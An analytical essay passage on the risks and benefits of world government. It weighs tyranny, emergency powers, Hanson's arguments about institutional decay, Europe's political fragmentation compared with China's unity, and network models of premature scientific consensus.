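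Whether a one-in-four risk of lasting tyranny is worth taking depends on what the world would face otherwise. Toby Ord's estimate implies an 84 per cent risk of extinction or irreversible collapse over a thousand years. If a lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, uniting the world would be worthwhile as long as it cut the other risks to below 59 per cent. But someone who put those other risks at 10 per cent should reject unification, because it would add more risk than it could remove.

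Caplan leaned against creating a global authority to reduce catastrophic risk. He thought that few problems in history had proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and that exaggerated fears of doom could lead people to set up a world government that later turned totalitarian. He also wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

A tyranny might not provide the promised safety either. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan points out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news. But Stalin also developed nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them priority over the rest of the economy. A world tyranny might therefore handle an asteroid well if its leaders took it seriously, but overlook an epidemic that local officials were too frightened to report.

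### Nowhere else to go

Bostrom shares part of this worry, even though his paper on the vulnerable world gives a reason for stronger global governance. He warned that such governance could create a single point of failure, a part whose failure or capture brings down the whole system. An ideology or interest group that took over a world government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He thought a world government might also be more prone to bureaucratic decay and to drifting from the public interest, because it would be further removed from ordinary people than national governments are.

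People often escape bad national governments by leaving. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, makes this the centre of his argument against world government. *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) sets out the argument, which he later updated for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A single voter has almost no chance of changing an election, so most voters have little reason to learn much about policy. When people choose where to live, which Somin calls voting with your feet, their decision takes effect, so they have a much better reason to find out what each place is like.

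World government would remove the second kind of choice and make the first kind worse. Voters who struggle to follow their own country's politics would have to judge policies for continents they knew almost nothing about. Somin also expects that a world democracy might not stay democratic, and he compares the average level of political development in the world today to Germany's in 1933 or Russia's in 1917. He imagines a world democracy with a 1 per cent chance of falling to dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance that it falls at some point is

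1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The Cato essay mistakenly gives 37 per cent, the chance that democracy survives, as the chance that it fails. The correct figure, 63 per cent, strengthens Somin's point, but it assumes that the annual risk never falls. If the risk began at 1 per cent a year and halved every twenty years as the new institutions settled, the total would level off at about 25 per cent. Somin himself guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of setting up a world government is far below 50 per cent.

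Somin acknowledges a weakness in his argument about exit. Most people who would like to leave a badly run country can't, because other countries won't admit them. A world government that abolished border controls could let far more people move between its provinces than can now move between states. Somin doubts that it would abolish them, since many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. Free movement also helps only if the provinces differ in ways people care about, since nobody could move away from a policy that the world government imposed everywhere.

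Tyranny is only one way the world could become permanently bad. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the arrangement on everyone else, as in Caplan's scenario. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the arrangement, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In a desired dystopia, people want the arrangement because they are mistaken about what matters and never find out.

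Ord's division complicates the choice between more coordination and less. Elections and the freedom to leave help against an enforced dystopia, but they do little about a desired one, because contented people wouldn't vote against it or leave. An undesired dystopia may need more coordination to end it. Suppose every country would prefer to stop an arms race, but none dares to stop first. Keeping power divided would protect them from a world tyrant but leave them trapped in the race.

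### How a limited authority could grow

Even an authority with the narrow powers Bostrom has in mind could become a tyranny if those powers grew after states set it up. They could grow during emergencies, for example, which researchers have studied closely in national governments.

More than nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). After allowing for the severity of each disaster, they found that natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that human rights suffered more where governments could more easily declare an emergency.

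In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A 4 per cent annual risk, for example, would rise to 7 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of this increase emergency powers cause, because a severe crisis can weaken a democracy on its own, and leaders who already want more power have a motive to declare an emergency.

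Governments can keep emergency powers by renewing them, as Egypt's did almost without interruption from 1981 to 2012. They can also write these powers into ordinary law, as France did in 2017 with some of the powers it had used since the Paris attacks of 2015. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, uses the term "stomp reflex" for the tendency of governments to seize and abuse such powers in a crisis. This tendency is not universal, and most COVID-19 states of emergency have ended.

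International bodies can also gain powers in this way. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization advised travellers to avoid Toronto, although no treaty clearly authorized it to issue such warnings. Two years later, its member states made this improvised power permanent by agreeing on rules that let its director-general declare an international emergency and make temporary recommendations. But they kept the power weak, since the recommendations expire after three months unless the organization renews them, and no state has to follow them.

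An authority could also expand because its original task leads to new ones. In Caplan's environmental example, states find it slow to negotiate a separate treaty for every problem, so they agree on one treaty covering them all and then put economic pressure on countries that stay out. Since environmental rules affect farming, transport, energy and industry, the agency enforcing the treaty ends up directing much of what used to be domestic policy. Somin adds that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises, despite constitutions meant to limit them.

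The European Union shows that sovereign states can transfer considerable powers to a common body without conquest, and Caplan thought it had gone perhaps halfway to a regional government. However, Britain left it in 2020. A union that members can leave has a reason to avoid going further than they will tolerate, and the national federations mostly lack that reason. Caplan also noted that the trend for countries to break up made world government unlikely in the near future.

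The public might not hold the authority to its limits. Bostrom suggests that if attackers had destroyed a few great cities, many people would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also describes how people could gradually accept more monitoring because it is convenient, until turning it into total surveillance would take little extra effort.

Finally, a small group could capture an authority without enlarging its mandate. During the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup failed within days. If a similar group seized a world authority that held the only nuclear weapons, no other power could deter it.

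### Thiel and the fear of catastrophe

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has made a religious version of this argument. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he spoke about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reported from recordings that Thiel expects this figure to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a New Testament phrase. The Antichrist would then use a supremely powerful government to take over the world. Thiel sees signs of a one-world system in tax treaties, financial surveillance and international sanctions.

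Thiel has since repeated the lectures in Rome and co-written two essays for the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Antichrist in the latest essay as a benevolent administrator who cites climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. Thiel took the lectures to Nashville in autumn 2026. An audience member summarized the theme in Blaze Media's *Peter Thiel has everything. Maybe he just wants to be 19 again* (2026) as a world dictator who would inevitably arise amid constant fearmongering and social decline.

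Without the prophecy, the claim resembles Caplan's 2008 warning that exaggerated fears of doom might become the reason for creating a world government. The studies of emergency powers give it some support within countries, but the international record gives it much less. Fear has so far done much more to strengthen national governments than to create a global one. After 1945, people had good reason to fear nuclear war, but governments built rival alliances instead of a world state. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded medical supplies.

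Thiel also misdescribes Bostrom's position. He named Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. Bostrom saw stronger governance partly as a way to let scientific and technological development continue safely, and he did not endorse it outright.

Several critics think Thiel has misidentified the danger. Reason noted that the columnist Ross Douthat had suggested to Thiel that Palantir's surveillance technology could become a tool of the Antichrist. Lichtenberg observed that with this theory Thiel condemns the people who want to regulate his businesses. He also objected that the theory closes the debate, since nobody can discuss the design of a carbon price in good faith with someone who regards it as a step towards the Antichrist. Thiel's financial interest does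 not make him wrong, but the objection about closing debate is serious, because a theory in which every proposal for coordination is preparation for tyranny can't help anyone tell a disease-reporting standard from a world police force.

Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why an Antichrist who ruled the world would halt technology that could increase his power. Caplan's chapter suggests that a world ruler with no rivals would gain little from new inventions and might lose control of them. But he would still have a reason to develop anything that made his rule more secure.

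Thiel accepts that the power best able to resist a world state might become one. According to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, he said that anything too weak to become the Antichrist would probably not be much good at restraining him, and he named the United States as a candidate for both roles. This makes his position harder to apply, because weakening international institutions removes one possible route to a world government but may leave a dominant country with fewer restraints.

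Thiel's lectures in Rome in March 2026 drew criticism from Catholics. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reported that Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, called Thiel a political theologian who had radicalized Western ideas of individuality, progress and competition. *Avvenire*, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops, complained that his description of the Antichrist would fit anyone who sets limits on progress, and that he wanted an elite of the very rich to replace democracy in the name of protecting humanity.

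In Nashville, Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical dealt with AI, of using the subject to distract people from sexual abuse in the Church. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* replied that Leo had named AI as a priority two days after his election in May 2025. Politico obtained the recordings and asked the Vatican for comment but got no response, according to Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon*.

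### Can states build an authority that nobody can seize?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a union of republics as an alternative to both a divided world and one commanded by a single centre. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people are insecure both when nobody restrains the violent and when nobody restrains the government. Such a union can guard against both dangers by limiting its members' ability to attack one another without gathering all their power at the centre. His main historical model is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states did not act as independent military powers towards one another, but they kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army and divided powers.

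Deudney's model addresses Caplan's fear more directly than a promise of good leaders would, because it leaves a bad leader less power to seize. But the American example is only partly encouraging. The union protected slavery for decades and then broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, after which the central government was stronger. The union also existed alongside other great powers. State militias could hope to resist a small federal army with similar weapons, but they would have had little chance against a government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

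Dividing armed force would also do little to protect against a pathogen that one person could make. That danger might require close monitoring of individuals, and Bostrom acknowledges that such a system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could use even an idle system against its own citizens. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took office.

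Bostrom proposes structured transparency as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and other details removed where possible. For example, a laboratory inspector might learn that someone had ordered a dangerous combination of materials without seeing that person's messages or political contacts.

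Dividing control of the system makes it harder to seize but also makes justified requests more likely to fail. Suppose five parties hold keys, all five keys are needed, and a would-be tyrant has an independent 10 per cent chance of gaining control of each. The chance of gaining all five is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But if each honest keyholder also has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified request, about 23 per cent of justified requests will fail. In an outbreak that leaves only hours to act, a refusal could be disastrous, and people would press for a way to override the keyholders.

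The one-in-100,000 figure also depends on the keyholders being independent. Five agencies offer little protection if one government appoints all their directors. An international system could spread the keys among rival states, which would be harder to capture together, but those states might refuse requests for their own reasons. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

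Bostrom also argues that building such a system need not increase the overall risk of tyranny. If nobody builds one in calm times, a frightened government may build a worse one in a crisis. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis that sets off a crash programme, and a 20 per cent chance that such a programme ends in tyranny. The risk from waiting is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. A careful early project that made the crash programme unnecessary would lower the total risk if its chance of ending in tyranny were below 6 per cent. He adds that even a project that raised the risk of tyranny might be worth having if it prevented enough destruction.

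The argument is sound if the early system takes the place of the later one. But a frightened government might instead take over the early system and remove its safeguards, and the builders' careful work would then have saved that government years of building its own.

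## Does rivalry between states produce progress worth protecting?

A world authority that nobody ever seized could still do harm by slowly getting worse at governing. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable, has argued this in a series of blog posts. He thinks that individual organizations tend to decay, that fields with many competitors stay healthy because better organizations replace worse ones, and that a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Many scholars similarly believe that Europe overtook China partly because Europe had many rulers while China usually had one. If they are right, making all states alike could prevent a great deal of progress, and nobody would notice the missing inventions.

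### Why a world government might decay

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson compares systems that renew themselves with systems that decay. Life on Earth has kept accumulating innovations, but each organism ages and dies. Industries with many different firms keep improving, although individual firms slow down as they get older. Empires rise and then fall. He leaves open which of these systems global governance most resembles.

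Hanson's clearest account of how decay happens concerns software. Programmers often begin with parts that work separately. When customers want new features or the hardware changes, the programmers make haphazard alterations that tie the parts together. Eventually a change to one part disturbs several others, so changes cost more and programmers make fewer of them. Reorganizing the code helps for a while, but owners almost always end up discarding a large system and starting again. Hanson thinks legal systems also become more tangled over time, and gives Justinian's simplification of Roman law as an example of a reorganization. A company with decaying software can often buy a rival's product, but people living under a decaying world government would have no working alternative to adopt or copy.

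Hanson's evidence for these comparisons is uneven. One study he cites found that a firm's risk of dying does not depend on its age, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms decay. He relies instead on a finding that older firms grow more slowly, but they may just have filled their markets. He also says that innovation falls greatly when very few firms dominate an industry. Both papers he cites for this examine an "inverted U", a pattern in which innovation peaks at a middling level of competition. If states behave like firms, that pattern would count against a single world government, but also against splitting the world into ever smaller rivals. In 2023 Hanson added more relevant evidence, a study of states themselves by Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and others, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

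A world government might try to keep competition alive among its provinces, as Bostrom suggested a good singleton could. Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Hanson imagines a dozen independent firms, each with its own chief executive, investors and published accounts, and then the same twelve units as divisions of one company. The divisions keep the same accounts and incentives, and the boss steps in only when they would gain by acting together. The single company should do at least as well as the separate firms, but data on profits suggest that the largest firms would usually do better if they split up.

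Hanson favors the explanation that bosses could leave their divisions alone but don't want to. A chief executive with little to do has trouble justifying high status and pay. The officials of a world federation would have similar reasons to interfere in its provinces, and Hanson thinks governments are even more prone to this than firms. Losses soon threaten a firm, but an inefficient state can carry on until war or revolt endangers it, and a world government would have no foreign wars to fear. He thinks nobody may have solved this problem yet, though he doesn't consider it insurmountable.

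He therefore expects a first attempt at world government to go badly if it comes soon, because it would promise more than it could deliver and, without foreign enemies, would inspire little loyalty. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he thinks existing forms of government can't manage a whole world well, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. He advises people who want one to improve the methods of governing first, since a later and better attempt would be more likely to survive.

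That advice conflicts with Bostrom's view that states must build the capacity to coordinate before a dangerous technology appears. It also assumes that a failed attempt would end, but Hanson himself sees a risk that a harmful world government with no outside threats would preserve itself.

### The danger of governing well

Decay limits how long a bad government can last, but Hanson claims that a competent world government could be more dangerous than an incompetent one because it could suppress competition more thoroughly. He came to this view through futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He hopes futarchy would govern far better than present systems, but admits that if it did, it could make very large governments practical, including a world government.

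The outcome would then depend on the goal. Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It might be very good at stopping rivals from arising, but cultural drift, his term for changes in values that competition no longer corrects, could still "shrink us comfortably toward extinction". A futarchy with a different goal, such as one that a collapsed civilization could not meet, might prevent the decline.

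*Dangers of Competent Governance* extends the point to governments of every size. Hanson suggests that ancient governments ran only a small part of life because they were not good at running more, and that this left room for the competition through which cultures evolved. More competent governments would leave less room, and their societies would decline faster if the governments pursued harmful goals but flourish if they pursued good ones. He expects this greater variation to be useful in the long run, despite a painful transition, because the successful societies could outlast the others.

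That reassurance holds only if there is more than one society. A single world government gets one choice of goal, and if it chooses wrongly, no other society is left to do better. The argument is speculative, since no country has governed itself by futarchy, but it would apply to any method that made a world government much more capable. It also undermines the common answer that better design would resolve fears about global institutions, because a better-designed institution would pursue a bad purpose as effectively as a good one, making the bad purpose harder to escape.

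### Many rulers in Europe and one in China

The idea that Europe benefited from being politically divided goes back at least to Montesquieu in the eighteenth century. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) summarizes its modern form, which it associates with the historians Eric Jones, Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel. Mokyr argues that Europe's many states created a competitive "market for ideas", which prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution. Scheidel stresses that no ruler could stop innovation everywhere, and that military competition pushed states to improve their institutions.

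Rivalry between states encouraged progress partly because people could move between them. The philosopher Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, left for Rotterdam in 1681 and published books there that the French authorities banned. The Cato Institute essay on world government defends the freedom to leave as a protection for people, and in cases like Bayle's it also protected ideas. Inventors and explorers could also look for another patron. The king of Portugal turned Columbus down, but Columbus eventually persuaded the Spanish monarchs to pay for his voyage. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, quote the geographer Jared Diamond's judgement that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

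An empire could also discourage new ideas without banning them. China's civil service examinations tested candidates on the Confucian classics and largely determined who entered the elite. An ambitious young man therefore had good reason to study those texts instead of mechanics or astronomy.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect of many rulers could be. Suppose that each ruler has an independent 80 per cent chance of suppressing a useful idea. Under one ruler, the idea survives 20 per cent of the time. Under ten, it survives somewhere unless all ten suppress it, so its chance of surviving is

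1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula. When power is divided among states, something most rulers would stop can continue wherever one ruler allows it. This protects heresies that turn out to be true, but also experiments that turn out to be lethal.

The benefit also depends on rulers deciding independently, and Hanson thinks modern rulers often don't. He describes an international community of policy-makers who are reluctant to depart from their consensus on subjects such as medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power. If he is right, a new idea has far fewer than two hundred separate chances of being adopted, even though the world has nearly two hundred governments.

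### Why Europe stayed divided

Two formal studies try to explain the difference between Europe and China. Ko and colleagues look at where invaders came from. China faced one severe threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe, while Europe faced smaller threats from several directions.

Their model treats a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Either one state rules the whole line or two states share it. Each state chooses where to put its capital and how large an army, *M*, to maintain. The army costs θ*M*², and its strength at distance *t* from the capital is *M* − β*t*², where β measures how quickly strength fades with distance. Invaders arrive at one end of the line or at both, and do less damage the further they travel. If a state leaves too many people unprotected, they revolt.

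A single empire survives a severe threat from one end of the continent more easily than two states would, because it can spend the whole continent's taxes on one frontier. Two states do better when threats come from both ends and armies weaken quickly with distance, because each can defend the end nearer its capital. If there are no invaders, the empire needs no army, but the two states still waste money arming against each other. When invaders do come, those armies protect at least as much of the continent as an empire would.

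Ko and colleagues tested part of this on Chinese records from 220 BC to AD 1839. They compared the number of nomadic attacks in each decade, which averaged 2.5, with whether one state ruled China. Each additional attack was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of unity in the same decade, but a 6.3 to 8.3 point higher chance in the long run. To check which caused which, they isolated the changes in attacks that were due to droughts and floods. This gave a larger estimate, about 20 points, but they advise caution because bad weather could affect unity in other ways. They couldn't repeat the test for Europe because the available counts of states there come only once a century.

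Other evidence fits the model's predictions. In 1750, taxes per person came to 27 per cent of a bare subsistence income in Europe and 6 per cent in China. China's population also rose and fell more sharply than Europe's. It shrank by about 30 million, or nearly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest.

Ko and colleagues offer only a conjecture about innovation. In the premodern world, people carried most technical knowledge in their heads, so it grew slowly with the population and disappeared quickly when many people died. China's deeper population collapses may have interrupted its progress more often. In this account, Europe's division helped by making disasters smaller, even if no dissidents moved between states.

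Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues examine a different explanation, which Diamond made famous. He argued that mountains, forests and indented coastlines divided Europe and kept any one state from conquering it. Critics objected that China is more mountainous. About a third of its traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

To test the idea, the researchers divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk in radius. Every hexagon starts as a separate state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs to AD 1500 in 500 five-year rounds. Neighbours fight more often where land is fertile, and the state with more resources is more likely to win. Rough ground and extreme temperatures make stalemates more likely, and border areas sometimes break away. Chance affects every war, so the researchers ran the simulation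 30 times.

They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's territory and adding the results. The score is 1 if one state holds the whole region and 0.2 if five equal states share it. China's average score passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds and approached 1 by the end, while Europe's was still around 0.2. The researchers then removed features of the landscape to see which ones mattered.

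| Feature removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Barriers of terrain, climate and sea | China unites first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Differences in how fertile the land is | Nearly the same as with nothing removed |
| Both | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

The position of China's mountains mattered more than their number. Most of them lie in the south and west, away from a large, fertile northern plain from which one state could conquer the rest of China. Europe's mountains separate several fertile regions of similar size, each of which could support its own state.

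The simulation was less accurate elsewhere. It produced several large states in sub-Saharan Africa, where, by the researchers' account, Ethiopia was the only lasting large farming state before 1500. In the Americas, its empires usually arose in Argentina and the eastern United States, but the most advanced states of the time were in Mesoamerica and the Andes. The results matched the historical record more closely after the researchers allowed for tropical disease, a later start to state formation in Africa and the slow spread of maize in the Americas. The simulation contains no inventors or economic growth, so it can explain why Europe stayed divided but can't show whether Europe gained from the division.

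Both studies make it less likely that Europe was divided because it was inventive, since they attribute the division to geography and invaders. But geography could also have helped the economy directly, for instance by giving more places access to sea trade, so knowing why Europe was divided doesn't tell us what effect the division had.

### Doubts about the European lesson

China was the most developed region in the world for much of recorded history, and it was usually one state. Bi Sheng made movable type in China in the 1040s, four centuries before Gutenberg. Jones himself, whom Ko and colleagues quote, thought China came "within a hair's breadth of industrializing in the fourteenth century".

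Supporters of the thesis can reply that unity also has advantages, since a large population produces more ideas and a large market spreads them. Ko and colleagues cite a growth model by the economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf that includes both this benefit of scale and the stronger incentive to innovate in a divided region. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe a related view, in which the balance between the two depends on the level of technology. On this view, officials trained in the classics could run a farming economy efficiently, but the system that produced them could not bring about a scientific revolution. These replies are reasonable, but they make the thesis harder to test, because it now fits a Chinese lead as easily as a European one.

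Timing is another difficulty, because Europe already had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300, yet China was ahead for most of that time. Southeast Asia was even more divided than Europe but did not industrialize first. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues distinguish its small, fragile states from Europe's medium-sized ones, which could compete for centuries without collapsing. The distinction is plausible, but it narrows the claim to a kind of division for which Europe is the main example.

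With so few cases, historians can't separate the effects of political division from those of Europe's other differences. Ko and colleagues list other possible causes, including later marriage, public poor relief, better education and the higher standing of inventors. Several of these explanations could be true together, and the first industrial revolution, in Britain, is a single case. Experiments with groups of problem-solvers can test the value of variety more directly, but on a much smaller scale than states.

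Rivalry also led to wars that killed Europeans and raised their taxes, but it is not clear that unity did less harm. Ko and colleagues count two wars in Europe and five in China that each killed more than five million people before 1750, although such figures are rough. China fought less often, but its worst wars brought down empires. Nomads or former nomads played a part in each of the main examples. A world state would face no outside invaders, but a rebellion or the collapse of its government could still cause a disaster of that kind.

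Nuclear weapons change the comparison much more. Early modern states could lose a war, learn from it and try again, and their neighbours could learn by watching. Hanson lists suppressing wars between states among the benefits of global governance, and this benefit has grown greatly since 1945.

Suppose a divided world's economy would grow by 2 per cent a year and a united world's by 1.5 per cent. After a century the divided world would be 7.2 times as rich as at the start, a level the united world would take 133 years to reach. Suppose also that rivalry brings a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a war that ends civilization, or about 18 per cent over the century, and that unity would remove this risk. The choice would then be between reaching that level of wealth 33 years later and running an 18 per cent risk of never reaching it. But this assumes that the united world keeps growing. If Hanson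 is right about decay, and growth eventually stopped, the united world might never reach that level either. Whether unity would slow progress or end it therefore matters more than the exact rate of growth.

### What this means for narrower agreements

Early modern rulers had power over religion, publishing, trade and war. A world government with the same range of powers would remove most of what makes rivalry valuable under the European thesis. An agreement to inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens would remove much less, because the states that signed it would still compete in most of science, in business and in how they govern, and a dissident could still move from one to another.

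Europe was never completely divided. Scholars wrote to one another across borders in Latin, and the Catholic Church was active in kingdoms that fought each other. Ko and colleagues cite the economic historian Philip Hoffman's view that the Church was crucial in stopping the Holy Roman emperors and the Habsburgs from dominating the continent. A common institution can therefore help keep power divided if it is strong enough to resist a ruler who seeks to dominate the continent but too weak to dominate it itself.

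Even a narrow rule, however, could have the effect Hanson fears within the subject it covers. If a line of pathogen research were banned worldwide, its supporters could not move to a country that allowed it, and some of that research might have led to vaccines. Hanson's own example is nuclear power. He thinks strict, globally coordinated regulation drove up costs and greatly reduced what the industry could achieve. If he is right about the cause, rules meant to prevent disasters held back a useful technology in many countries at once, even though no world government imposed them.

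How much learning a universal rule prevents depends partly on how far the damage from a mistake can spread. Rivalry between states helps people learn when a failure harms one country and the others can see what went wrong. It helps much less when one country's failure could kill people everywhere. The European evidence is therefore a weak argument against a common ban on releasing self-spreading organisms, but a better argument against making every country prevent such releases in the same way. For example, one government might license its laboratories while another requires them to carry insurance, and after ten years they could compare how many accidents each had.

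## When does a shared approach make everyone wrong together?

Comparing licensed laboratories with insured ones is useful only if governments keep both systems running long enough to see a difference. If an early accident under one system persuaded every government to adopt the other, nobody would learn whether the accident was bad luck. A group can settle on the worse option this way even if everyone in it reasons sensibly and nobody forces the choice. Uniform rules also create a separate risk, because even the best rule anyone knows would, if it failed, fail everywhere at once. Researchers have studied premature agreement mostly with models of scientists, and simultaneous failure mostly in banking.

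### Four researchers and a new treatment

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), asked whether scientists always do better when they see more of one another's results. In his example, four medical researchers choose between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that could be better or worse. Each uses the treatment that seems more likely to be better. The new one is better, but nobody knows this yet.

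A and B doubt the new treatment and stay with the old one, while C and D try the new one. Both happen to get discouraging results, of a kind that has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66, which is odds of about 1.94 to 1. After both results, the odds are

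1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.86 to 1,

which is a probability of 0.46, so D gives up on the new treatment.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When the researchers share their results, all four end up using the old treatment. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. If D had not heard about C's trial, D would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error. The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

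Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He compared three ways of linking researchers and ran the model 10,000 times for each network. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds one person connected to everyone, and in a complete network all researchers see each other's results. The cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was fastest when it succeeded.

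He found much the same trade-off when he tested every possible network of three to six people. Unlucky results reached fewer people at once in the sparse networks, so someone usually kept testing the new treatment. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people switched treatments in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. But sparse communication helps only when the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and the sparse ones take longer.

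### How often would this happen?

Zollman had made the two treatments very hard to tell apart, with the old one succeeding 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of values. In groups of ten, with each researcher treating 1,000 patients a round, the cycle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent.

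Larger groups also gained less from sparse communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Sparse communication therefore helps mainly when there are few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that people should worry less about the effect in real scientific communities, though they did not rule it out.

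Governments facing catastrophic risks may be closer to those conditions than most scientists are. Pandemics are rare, each one provides little evidence about which policies work, and governments often copy one another, so few of them decide independently. But some policies differ in their effects by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. Governments also choose policies for reasons other than evidence, which the model leaves out. The model is a good reason to look for this problem in international policy, but it can't show how common the problem is.

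Rosenstock and colleagues also object to the obvious remedy of withholding data, because the problem is having too little of it. A group can instead avoid settling early if some members keep testing the unpopular option, or if everyone demands more data before dropping it. They also cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants only want to promote their own view and better-connected groups do better. States could likewise publish all their accident records and agree that a few states will keep using a different safety method for ten years.

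### Simulations and experiments with harder problems

Most policy problems have more than two possible answers. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (David Lazer and Allan Friedman, 2007) simulates a problem with just over a million. Each of 100 simulated people holds an answer made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depends on five others, so changing one can make several others worse. In each round, people copy the best answer among their contacts if it beats their own. Otherwise, they try changing one choice and keep the change if it helps.

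When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved quickly but then stopped improving, because they had all copied the same good answer and no single change could make it better. When people stood in a line and saw only their neighbours, an answer took 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other, which left time for better ones to develop. These groups did worse at first but better in the end. Spreading answers slowly had no such benefit on simple problems, where small improvements always lead to the best answer.

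Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in 2012 and got the opposite result. In 256 online games, groups of 16 players had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil. Each player could see how three others were doing, but in some groups the links let information spread faster across the whole group. Those groups did better, even though the researchers had designed the maps to reward long exploration. Mason and Watts attributed the conflict with earlier simulations to the simulations' assumption that people follow a fixed rule about when to copy. In the games, the links between players affected how much they explored.

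On the oil map, a player stuck in a poor spot could jump to any other, but inventors can often reach a good design only through earlier ones. Derex and Boyd (2016) thought the map missed this important feature of technology, so in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* they built a game in which discoveries depended on previous ones.

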